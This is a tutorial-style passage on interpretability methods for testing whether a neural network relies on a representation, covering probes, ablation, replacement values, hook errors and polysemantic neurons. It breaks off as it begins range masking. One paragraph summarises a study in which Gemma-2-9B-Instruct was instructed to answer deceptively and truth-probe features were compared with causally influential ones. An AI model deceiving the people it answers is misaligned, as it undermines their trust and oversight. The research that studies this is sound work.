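# Masking neurons and activation ranges to test whether a model relies on an internal representation

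## What does it mean for a model to rely on a representation, and how can an intervention test it?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Researchers can record all of these numbers and often find some that vary with a familiar property, such as the topic of a text or whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. These numbers may vary with the property without the network using them. One way to test whether it does use them is to overwrite them while the network runs and measure what it can no longer do. This is called ablation, lesioning or masking, and it is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute by looking inside them.

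Whole-neuron masking overwrites one of the network's internal units on every input, while range masking works more finely, overwriting the unit only when its value falls in an interval typical of one concept.

When masking is used as a causal test, "causal" refers to cause and effect inside the network. This is unrelated to the usual meaning of "causal masking" in language model engineering, which is an attention mask that hides later words from the model while it predicts the next one.

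### Terms and a running example

One example of a model is a news classifier, a network that receives a headline and returns one of four topics: world, sports, business or science. It computes in layers, each of which works on the outputs of earlier layers. An activation is the number a unit inside the network outputs for a given input. The activations of a layer form a vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Depending on the study, the vector may be the hidden state that one layer passes to the next, the inside of a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block that processes each word position separately), or the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between word positions.

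A concept is a labelled property of inputs, here "sports news". A representation is a pattern of activations that varies with a concept. If a neuron's activation is near 2 on sports headlines and near 0 on other headlines, that neuron is part of a representation of sports news. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations, without changing the network.

Accuracy is the share of headlines that the classifier labels correctly. Confidence is the probability it gives to an answer, and it can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing any labels. The chance level is the accuracy expected from a model with no information about the answer, which is 25% for four equally common topics.

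Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words, and a rise after an intervention indicates general damage. Perplexity can change independently of performance on a task. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed a small language model, Pythia 160M, through its early training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, or from a perplexity of about 42 to about 15. Yet at step 2,000 it picked the right one of two names in only 32% of test sentences, below the chance level of 50%.

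A model relies on a representation for a task when changing the representation changes the model's output in the way we would expect from the concept it represents. If the news classifier relies on a representation of sports news, weakening that representation should make it worse at labeling sports headlines in particular. If it instead mislabeled headlines on every topic, that would show little more than that the intervention damaged something important.

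### Decoding a concept and using it

A probe can detect sports news from a classifier's activations even if the classifier doesn't use those activations to recognise sports news. A very small network shows how this can happen.

Suppose the task is only to tell sports from everything else, and the network has two hidden neurons, $a$ and $b$. Neuron $a$ is 1 on every sports headline and 0 on every other. Neuron $b$ is 1 when the headline names a team. In a test set of 1,000 headlines, half of them sports, that happens on 450 of the sports headlines and on 50 of the others. The output is

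$$p(\text{sports}) = \sigma(0 \cdot a + 6 \cdot b - 3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1. A probe on neuron $a$ scores 100%. The network itself scores 90%, because it goes by $b$ alone. Overwrite $a$ with 0 on every headline and the output stays the same to the last decimal. Overwrite $b$ with 0 and the network gives every headline a 5% probability of being sports, answers "not sports" throughout, and drops to the chance level of 50%.

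The example uses a weight of exactly zero for simplicity. In a wider network, the same thing happens whenever a concept shifts the activations along a direction $d$ for which the downstream weights $W$ give $Wd = 0$, which is possible even if no single weight is zero.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes two other ways probes can mislead. A probe may pick up a correlate of the concept, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Probe scores also don't measure how much a concept matters inside the network. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on the speech model wav2vec2 recover the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the speaker's identity does more to shape the representation.

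Trained networks show the same gap as the toy example between what a probe can read and what the network uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials that a language model had answered wrong, 37 times the chance level. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found final-layer activations from which a probe could read the count but which no longer affected the answer. It found the reverse in the middle layers, where overwriting certain activations flipped the answer although probes could read little about the count from them.

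In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a truth probe uses overlap with those that affect the model's answers. The probe was for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes activations as many features with few active at once, to get a common list of features. They ranked these features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small part of either list.

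They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference shrank when they ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other (12.2% against 8.5%), so the more cautious reading is that a high probe weight is a poor guide to a feature's influence on the model, though better than none.

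### Two rankings of the same neurons

If decoding and use were equivalent, ranking neurons by how much they reveal about a concept would give the same order as ranking them by how much removing them hurts performance. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared these rankings in five language models. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them back. A neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output. The researchers first used ablation and several control questions to select between one and nine heads in each model, then ranked the neurons inside those heads both ways.

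Their decoding measure is information gain. They sorted each neuron's activations into 8 bins with equal numbers of examples and computed how much knowing the bin $B$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$ (a network question or an ordinary one):

$$IG = H(Y) - \sum_{b} P(B = b)\, H(Y \mid B = b),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Their causal measure is the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$ after they set the neuron's activation $n$ to zero:

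$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \mid x;\ n \leftarrow 0)\right].$$

In the toy network, these formulas rank neurons $a$ and $b$ in opposite orders. Neuron $a$ has an information gain of 1 bit, the maximum, and an ablation effect of 0. Neuron $b$ has an information gain of 0.53 bits and an ablation effect of 1.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

The five real models gave mixed results. The last column of the table shows how well the neuron with the largest ablation effect detects network questions, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

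| Model | Heads in the search | Top neuron under the two rankings | AUC of the top ablation neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | same neuron | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | different heads | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | same head, different neuron | 0.665 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | same head, different neuron | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | same head, different neuron | 0.969 |

The rankings agree on the top neuron in one model out of five. They agree on the top head in four, but Qwen3-8B should not count towards that because it had only one head left to choose from. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron whose removal hurt most was no better a detector than a neuron picked at random (0.665 against an average of 0.728).

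It is less clear how much this result means, because the comparison covers only the top neuron in each ranking, from a single run per model, and two nearly equal neurons could swap places by chance. The measures also differ slightly, since the information gain uses the neuron's value at the last word position while the ablation silences it at every position. Kadir and colleagues suspect that several neurons carry overlapping versions of a signal, so no single one is indispensable even though each is informative. That fits the results, but they did not test this by removing neurons together.

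### Overwriting one variable and rerunning the rest

The logic of an intervention is that of a controlled experiment with a sample size of one input, repeated over many inputs.

1. Run the model on a headline and record its output.
2. Run it again on the same headline, up to the neuron under test. Everything upstream takes the same values as before, because the input and the weights are the same.
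3. Write a replacement value over the neuron's activation. This may be zero, an average, or a value from another headline, and the choice affects the result.
4. Let everything downstream compute from the new value, and compare the output with the one on record.

Any difference between the two outputs comes from the overwriting, since nothing else changed. By contrast, a doctor cannot give the same patient drug A and drug B and compare the outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) noted in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that neural networks don't have this problem, because researchers can run the same sentence under any intervention they specify.

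The notation for this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write $do(h := \tilde{h})$ for replacing an internal state $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and leaving the rest of the computation intact. An intervention compares

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y).$$

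A probe uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which describe what occurs alongside a value of $h$ that the researcher observes rather than sets. The toy network shows how this differs from intervening. The network outputs "sports" for 10% of the headlines on which $a$ happens to be 0, because all 500 are non-sports headlines and 50 of them name a team. After $do(a := 0)$, it outputs "sports" 50% of the time, the same as before the intervention. Observation alone would show a strong association between $a$ and the output, even though overwriting $a$ doesn't change how often the network outputs "sports".

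The value assigned in $do$ needs a justification. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) against treating zero as the absence of the representation, since a neuron's resting value may not be zero.

Removing a representation and inserting one are different tests. In interpretability a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it hurts the behaviour, and sufficient if inserting it where it was missing produces the behaviour. Both are matters of degree. Kadir and colleagues measured them with pairs of prompts. The retrieval prompt $x^E$ contains a website's record and asks for its IP address. The control prompt $x^C$ contains the same record and asks for the website's category. With $O$ for a head's output, and $O^E$ and $O^C$ for its values on the two prompts, necessity and sufficiency are

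$$N = \log p(y^* \mid x^E) - \log p(y^* \mid x^E, do(O := O^C)),$$

$$S = \log p(y^* \mid x^C, do(O := O^E)) - \log p(y^* \mid x^C).$$

In both formulas, $y^*$ is the answer to the retrieval question. $N$ measures how much the model loses when the head behaves as it would if the address had not been requested, and $S$ measures how much the address gains when the head behaves as it would if the address had been requested.

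Inserting a representation and removing it can have effects of very different sizes. Kadir and colleagues applied the formulas to all the selected heads of a model at once. In Qwen3.5-4B, inserting the retrieval values into the control prompt raised the log-probability of the address by 9.35 nats, which multiplies its probability by more than ten thousand. Removing them from the retrieval prompt lowered the log-probability by only 0.10 nats. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 1.22 and, to three decimals, zero. The researchers suggest that removal had little effect because the models already gave the right answer a probability close to 1, so a modest change did not show. Redundancy would produce the same pattern. If two components carry the address and either is enough, removing one has no effect, but inserting one works. When a behaviour needs both components, the pattern is reversed, and removing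 either one breaks the behaviour while inserting only one has no effect.

### Ablation as a lesion study

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat ablation as the same inference applied to a neural network, and formalize it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one, such as a neural network. Roughly, intervening on the simple model must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the network.

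For an ablation the simple model needs only three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is a switch that stands at 0 while the network runs normally and at 1 once the researcher has erased concept $C$. The input and the switch both act on the output:

$$Y = \begin{cases} A_C(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and } A_C \text{ covers } x, \\ \text{the network's ordinary output} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

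The researcher has to specify $A_C$, the degraded behaviour expected from a network without the concept. For sports news, $A_C$ would cover the sports headlines and give them wrong topics. The ablation succeeds if the masked classifier behaves as this small model predicts, failing on sports headlines and labelling all the others as before. It fails if it damages performance on every topic or changes nothing. Real networks seldom match such a model exactly, and the theory allows for degrees of fit.

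The switch only indicates whether the concept has been removed, and no variable in the three-variable model takes the values "sports" or "business". This is why, as Geiger and colleagues observe, an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how it uses it. To learn how, researchers use interchange interventions, also known as activation patching, which replace an activation with the one from a run on a different input. A hypothesis about what the activation encodes then predicts a particular output for every pair of inputs.

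### Early work

Experiments of this kind on modern networks are not much older than the vocabulary. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, clamped units of image classifiers to zero, one at a time and in growing groups. A unit was a single neuron in one network and a whole feature map (the output of one filter across the image) in the others. At the time, many researchers singled out units that were active for one class of image, on the assumption that these were the important ones. The team scored each unit's selectivity as

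$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is its mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its mean on all the others. Selectivity said almost nothing about the damage from ablation in a network trained on handwritten digits (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on small photographs the more selective units mattered less, if anything (−0.428).

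That result depends on averaging over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy for each class and found units that mattered a lot for a few classes but only slightly more than random directions for overall accuracy. The relevant measure of whether a network relies on a concept is its accuracy on inputs that contain that concept.

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models two years later. The method comes from causal inference, where it separates a drug's direct effect from its indirect effects, such as that of the aspirin patients take for its side effects. For example, after "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%, and this change is the total effect. To measure one neuron's share, they kept the word "nurse"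 and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". The resulting change in the probabilities is the neuron's indirect effect. They found that much of the effect of gender passes through a small part of the network.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with intervention in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the final hidden state of the language model BERT, deleted the direction the probe had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they used the edited state to predict words. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Deleting detailed part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94%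 to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 56%.

The study's most dramatic result deserves less weight because the deletion was so large. Removing grammatical dependency labels lowered word prediction accuracy to 7%, but it took out 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and random deletion on that scale lowered accuracy to 12%. Elazar and colleagues also held that a model cannot use a property if a probe detects it no better than chance. That seems too strict given the counting experiments in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, which show that a probe can do badly on activations that still affect the model's answer.

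### A ladder of claims

Evidence about a representation can support claims of different strengths. Pearl distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals, and Joshi and colleagues apply the distinction to a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim is about what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

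*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a five-rung ladder that fits masking experiments more closely. Here is how it applies to a neuron in the news classifier.

- Correlation: the neuron's activation tends to be higher on sports headlines.
- Decodability: a probe can tell from the activation whether a new headline is about sports.
- Intervention effect: overwriting the neuron changes the output, and by more than the same treatment of comparable neurons does.
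- Specific causal contribution: the change falls on sports headlines and largely spares the rest.
- Mechanistic role: there is an account of what makes the neuron active and of how later layers turn its activation into a label.

Huang's results show that the fourth rung can be hard to reach. Five attention heads in GPT-2 small clearly mattered for a word-copying task. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task was inconclusive (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims only the third rung.

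Dahiya and Blondin examined the below-chance model described earlier more closely. Their test sentences run like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia 160M scored "Mary" 0.75 below "John" in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Replacing the hidden state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had another name there put "Mary" 0.20 ahead. But random numbers of the same overall magnitude had almost the same effect, putting "Mary" 0.17 ahead. The gain came from disrupting the state, so it doesn't show what the state encoded.

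So Dahiya and Blondin designed an intervention whose result would depend on content. They chose a set of attention heads that seemed to promote the repeated name and changed only what those heads received from its first mention, substituting the other name. In all four models they tested this way (two with 160 million parameters, one with 410 million and one with a billion), the heads' contribution moved away from the original name and towards the substituted one. The substitution should not have redirected the heads if they merely favoured "John" for some general reason, so this result supports the claim that they copy the identity of the name they receive.

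## What does masking a whole neuron do to the model?

Researchers who use whole-neuron masking usually mask a group of neurons, because a layer with hundreds or thousands of them can often do without any single one. They rank the neurons by how closely each is associated with a concept and mask those at the top of the list. For example, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, masked between 30% and 50% of the neurons in one layer of several small language models.

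For the news classifier and the concept "sports news", the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run labelled headlines through the model and record one layer's activations.
2. Rank the layer's neurons for sports news and select a share from the top.
3. Choose a replacement value for each selected neuron.
4. Run new headlines through the model with those values written in.
5. Compare accuracy with the baseline, which is the unmodified model's accuracy on the same headlines. Do this separately for the sports headlines, which carry the target concept, and for the world, business and science headlines, which carry the auxiliary concepts.

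The effect of masking a neuron depends strongly on its layer. When Haider and colleagues masked neurons in the second and third of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy fell by about 70 percentage points on the target concept and about 50 on the auxiliary ones. When they masked neurons in the last layer, it fell by 57 points on the target concept and 6 on the auxiliary ones. Activations for different concepts overlap heavily in the early layers, so masking there reduces accuracy on nearly all of them.

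### Choosing the neurons

Haider and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the neurons of a hidden state. The activation of neuron $j$ on input $x$ is $h_j(x)$, and $X_c$ is the set of training inputs that carry concept $c$.

- Mean absolute activation, $\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} |h_j(x)|$, favours neurons with large values on the concept, whether positive or negative.
- Probe weight, $|w_{cj}|$, is the size of the weight that a linear probe for the concept gives to the neuron.
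- Difference of class means, $\sum_{c,c'} |q_j(c) - q_j(c')|$, adds up how far the neuron's average activation $q_j$ moves between each pair of concepts. It gives one ranking for the whole dataset rather than one per concept.

They tested each ranking by masking its top 30% of neurons and measuring accuracy on short texts labelled by emotion. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model from Meta.

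| Ranking | GPT-2, target | GPT-2, auxiliary | Llama, target | Llama, auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | 73.5 | 10.3 | 80.5 | 51.1 |
| Difference of class means | 52.4 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Probe weight | 5.2 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 16.9 |

Masking the neurons that the probe weighted most had little effect on GPT-2, which fits the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by mean absolute activation for the rest of their study because masking the top neurons in that ranking hurt the target concept most. But the comparison slightly favors this ranking, because it picks the neurons that zeroing will change most. Zeroing a neuron with an activation of 20 changes it by 20, while zeroing one with an activation of 0.2 changes it by only 0.2. A probe tends to rank neurons with large activations lower, because they need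 only small weights to affect its output. Some of the 73.5 points may therefore come from the size of the change rather than from anything to do with emotion.

In the Llama columns, masking by difference of class means has a different problem. It reduced performance on the auxiliary emotions exactly as much as on the target, so it was not selective for the target.

A ranking can also take the model's output into account. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in language and reasoning, using a method called attribution patching. Their neurons are coordinates inside the MLP layers. Each test item is a pair of prompts with different right answers, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". With $x$ for the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ for the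 alternative and $m$ for the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one, the score of a neuron is

$$\left(h_j(x) - h_j(\tilde{x})\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}.$$

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to "keys" and "key" and changing it would shift the choice of verb. The score estimates the effect of overwriting the neuron, based on the slope at the current activation. Han and colleagues then masked the top 0.1% of neurons to check the estimate directly.

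### Choosing the replacement value

There are four common choices for what to write over $h_j(x)$.

- Zero: $h_j(x) \leftarrow 0$.
- The mean over a dataset of $N$ inputs: $h_j(x) \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_j(x_i)$.
- A resampled value: $h_j(x) \leftarrow h_j(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random.
- A counterfactual value: $h_j(x) \leftarrow h_j(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a version of $x$ altered so that the right answer changes.

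Zero is the oldest and simplest replacement value, but it can mislead. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Activations may have a large component in some direction that hardly varies from one input to the next. This component carries almost no information about the input, but later layers may rely on it as a constant, like the "+ 5" in a formula. Setting it to zero removes the constant and performance collapses, which makes it look as though the component carried important information.

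A small change to the earlier two-neuron network shows the effect. In that network, neuron $b$ was 1 when a headline named a team and 0 otherwise, and the output was $\sigma(6b - 3)$. Add a neuron $c$ that stays between 9.9 and 10.1 on every headline, regardless of topic, and let the output be

$$p(\text{sports}) = \sigma(6b + 0.5c - 8).$$

Since $0.5 \times 10 - 8 = -3$, the network behaves almost exactly as before and still scores 90%. With $c$ set to zero, a headline that names a team gets $\sigma(-2)$, a 12% probability of being sports, and any other headline gets $\sigma(-8)$, or 0.03%. The network then labels every headline "not sports" and scores 50%, which is chance. Zeroing $b$, the only neuron that carries information about the topic, also gives 50%.

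| Replacement value | Accuracy after overwriting $b$ | Accuracy after overwriting $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 50% | 90% |
| Resampled | 50% | 90% |
| Counterfactual | 10% | 90% |

Every replacement value except zero distinguishes the two neurons. Setting $b$ to its mean of 0.5 gives every headline an output of about 50%, which is no better than a guess. A resampled $b$ comes from a random headline, so it is right half the time. The counterfactual value is worse than no information, because a sports headline gets its $b$ from a headline on another topic, which usually names no team, and the network then labels the sports headline wrongly with full confidence.

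Belrose and colleagues therefore replace a direction $u$ by its mean instead of deleting it. With $x$ now standing for the activation vector itself, $\bar{x}$ for its mean over a dataset and $P_u$ for the projection onto $u$, the edited vector is

$$x' = x + P_u(\bar{x} - x).$$

When $u$ points along a single neuron, this formula amounts to ordinary mean replacement.

### Activations outside the usual range

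The constant neuron is one example of a wider problem. Training adjusts the later layers to the activations that reach them, but it doesn't determine how they respond to patterns that never occur. Masking can easily create such an off-distribution pattern. The model may then fail because its later layers receive an unfamiliar input rather than because a concept is missing.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, divide the damage from masking into the loss of the information the neuron was providing and added noise, which grows as the replacement value moves away from the neuron's usual value. Most of the attention neurons they examined had activations centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two peaks. If a neuron is near 3 on half of all inputs and near 7 on the rest, replacing its activation with the mean would set it to 5,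 a value it never takes. They proposed "peak ablation", which instead uses the neuron's most common value.

To compare the methods, they masked the same randomly chosen attention neurons with each one. Each method therefore removed the same information, so the differences in accuracy must come from the replacement values. When they masked half of the neurons in Mistral 7B, a mid-sized language model, next-word prediction accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. It fell to between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampled values. The ranking differed in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. When they masked 90% of its neurons, zero did slightly better than the mean and clearly better than the peak value.

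Resampled values may have performed poorly because Pochinkov and colleagues replaced half of the attention neurons, taking the new values from random characters, random words or unrelated generated text. The later layers then received half of one input and half of another, a combination that could be abnormal even if each value was normal on its own. Belrose and colleagues chose resampling for some of their experiments because the model itself produces the values, so the edited state should stay close to the usual distribution. But they replaced only ten directions, at one word position at a time.

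For example, suppose two neurons always have equal activations, so the layer produces pairs such as (2, 2) and (5, 5). Replacing the first neuron's activation in (5, 5) with 2 gives (2, 5). Each neuron normally takes both of these values, but the network never produces that pair. The pairs it does produce all lie on a line, which is a simple example of a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible activations.

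Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose that edits should stay on this surface. Their "manifold constraint hypothesis" holds that, of two edits with equal effect on the target concept, the one that keeps to the manifold will do less harm to other concepts. Their method takes an activation vector and finds its nearest neighbours among vectors from ordinary inputs. It then works out the main directions in which these neighbours vary and moves the vector only along those directions. If $r$ is the average distance to the neighbours, the edit from $x$ to $x'$ must also satisfy

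$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon r,$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how large a fraction of that distance the edit may cover.

Avitan and colleagues tested the idea in 119 settings, covering 13 language models as well as image representations. They used probes to measure what could still be read from the edited vectors, and found that constrained edits balanced erasing the target with preserving other concepts better than matching unconstrained edits did. The results support the hypothesis for information that a probe can decode, but they do not show how much it matters for what a model then does with the edited activations. Whole-neuron masking meets neither condition, because it moves the activations along the neuron's own axis and as far as the replacement value requires.

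### How much the choice changes the result

Han and colleagues repeated their masking experiment with three kinds of replacement value on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. They divided the 46 tasks into four domains, masked the top neurons for one task, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the average fall on tasks in other domains.

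| Domain of the masked neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Masking hurt the neurons' own domain more under all three methods, so this pattern is unlikely to be a by-product of one kind of replacement. But counterfactual values lowered same-domain accuracy by two to eight times as much as the other methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the counterfactual value actively pushing the model towards a wrong answer, as in the toy network. How they selected the neurons probably contributed too, because attribution patching estimates the effect of this same replacement and so picks the neurons most sensitive to it. A fall of 32.9 points under counterfactual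 values is therefore not comparable with a fall of 8.0 under the mean, and neither figure measures how much of the model's ability "resides" in the neurons.

Two studies found that replacing activations with their mean can be less safe than replacing them with zero, contrary to what the argument about constants might suggest. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) masked the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest mean activation in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people would prefer them. They trained six models on each of three objectives and repeated each training run with different random seeds. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and objective, accuracy varied more between runs with the mean than with zero, often by a wide margin. For SmolLM2-135M, one of the smaller models, trained on helpfulness,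 the variance was 42.7 with the mean and 1.75 with zero.

The average accuracies were erratic as well. The task is to pick the better of two responses, so chance is 50%. When the neurons were set to zero, the models scored between 48% and 68%, as one would expect of models that have lost useful information. When the neurons were set to their means, the models scored between 7% and 79%. A score of 7% is so far below chance that mean replacement seems to have done more than remove information. Tanwar and Atanasova used zeros in the rest of their work for this reason. They do not explain the instability. One possibility is that many of these neurons are nearly inactive on most inputs and very active on a few, which would make the mean a value they seldom take.

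Haider and colleagues also found that replacing activations with their mean did more harm than setting them to zero. They selected neurons in Llama for categories of encyclopedia article, masked them, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 7.0 before masking. Zeroing the neurons raised perplexity by 5.2 on average. Using their mean activations raised it by 7.4 to 8.8, even though those means were computed on Wikipedia text too. Halving the activations raised it by only 2.9 to 3.7.

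So no replacement value is neutral in every network. Results are more dependable when they hold across methods, as Han and colleagues' domain pattern did.

### Masking in the wrong place

A researcher can choose good neurons and a sensible replacement value and still accidentally overwrite something else. Huang found such an error while auditing existing code for GPT-2 small.

Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers for every word position. The block joins these end to end into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection. The result also has 768 numbers, but each can depend on all 12 heads. The code that Huang audited used a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the numbers at a chosen point in the network. It tried to remove the first head by setting the first 64 numbers to zero, the second by setting the next 64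 to zero, and so on, but it attached the hook to the block's final output, where the heads no longer occupied separate slices.

Imagine a block with two heads that output one number each, 3 and 1, and an output projection that returns their sum and their difference:

$$(3,\ 1) \rightarrow (3 + 1,\ 3 - 1) = (4,\ 2).$$

Removing the first head properly means setting its 3 to zero before the projection, which gives $(1, -1)$. Setting the first output to zero instead gives $(0, 2)$, which deletes part of the second head's contribution and leaves the first head's 3 as most of the remaining output.

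Huang measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads on a word-copying task, once with the faulty hook and once with a hook placed before the projection. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, close to zero. They differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the mean effect of removing a randomly chosen head. The two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five would also share no heads 84% of the time, so the faulty method was about as informative as picking heads at random. The result recurred in DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, with a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared heads.

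This error is easy to make because the faulty code still runs, accuracy or log-probability still changes, and some heads still rank highest. Huang uses automatic tests to check that the hook zeroes the whole intended slice and leaves the others unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. The same error is possible in an MLP layer, which also has an output projection. Han and colleagues located their neurons just before that projection. Even when the hook is in the right place, the replacement value still has to be chosen. Huang's corrected method still uses zeros, and Huang acknowledges that some of the measured effect could come from the unfamiliar activations this creates.

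### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Masking a whole neuron removes everything it does, even when the mask is well placed and the replacement value is harmless. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron in the news classifier might have an activation near 2 on sports headlines and near 5 on business headlines. Masking it to test its role in detecting sports news also removes a signal for business news.

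Haider and colleagues estimated how common this is by ranking GPT-2's neurons separately for each concept in a dataset and comparing the top 30% of each list. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was in the top 30% for more than one concept. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the top groups for the two labels overlapped by more than 60%. Masking the top group for positive reviews therefore also masks most of the top group for negative ones.

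This figure is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. Two random selections of 30% would already overlap by 30%, so the observed overlap is about twice what chance would give. The ranking also uses absolute activation, so a neuron whose activation is always large ranks high for every concept, whether or not it distinguishes between them. Neuron $c$ in the toy network would top the lists for both sports and non-sports headlines. Haider and colleagues found at least one similar neuron in GPT-2. Neuron 675 was in the top 5% for all four topics of a news dataset, yet its activations on the four topics overlapped completely. Neuron 480 was also in the top 5% for every topic, but its activations differed partly between topics, which is closer to what "responding to several concepts" suggests.

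Masking either kind of neuron can harm the auxiliary concepts, but for different reasons. Zeroing a neuron like 675 may remove a constant that later layers depend on for every topic, which a better replacement value could prevent. A neuron like 480 carries signals for several topics in one number, so overwriting it on every input erases them all, whatever the replacement value. Range masking is meant to avoid this by leaving values outside the masked range unchanged.

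## How is an activation range found and intervened on?

A neuron that responds to several concepts may take different values for each. If its activations are near 2 on sports headlines and near 5 on business headlines, an activation of 2.1 suggests that the headline is about sports. To check whether a neuron does this, researchers group its activations by the concept of the input and examine the distribution for each concept.

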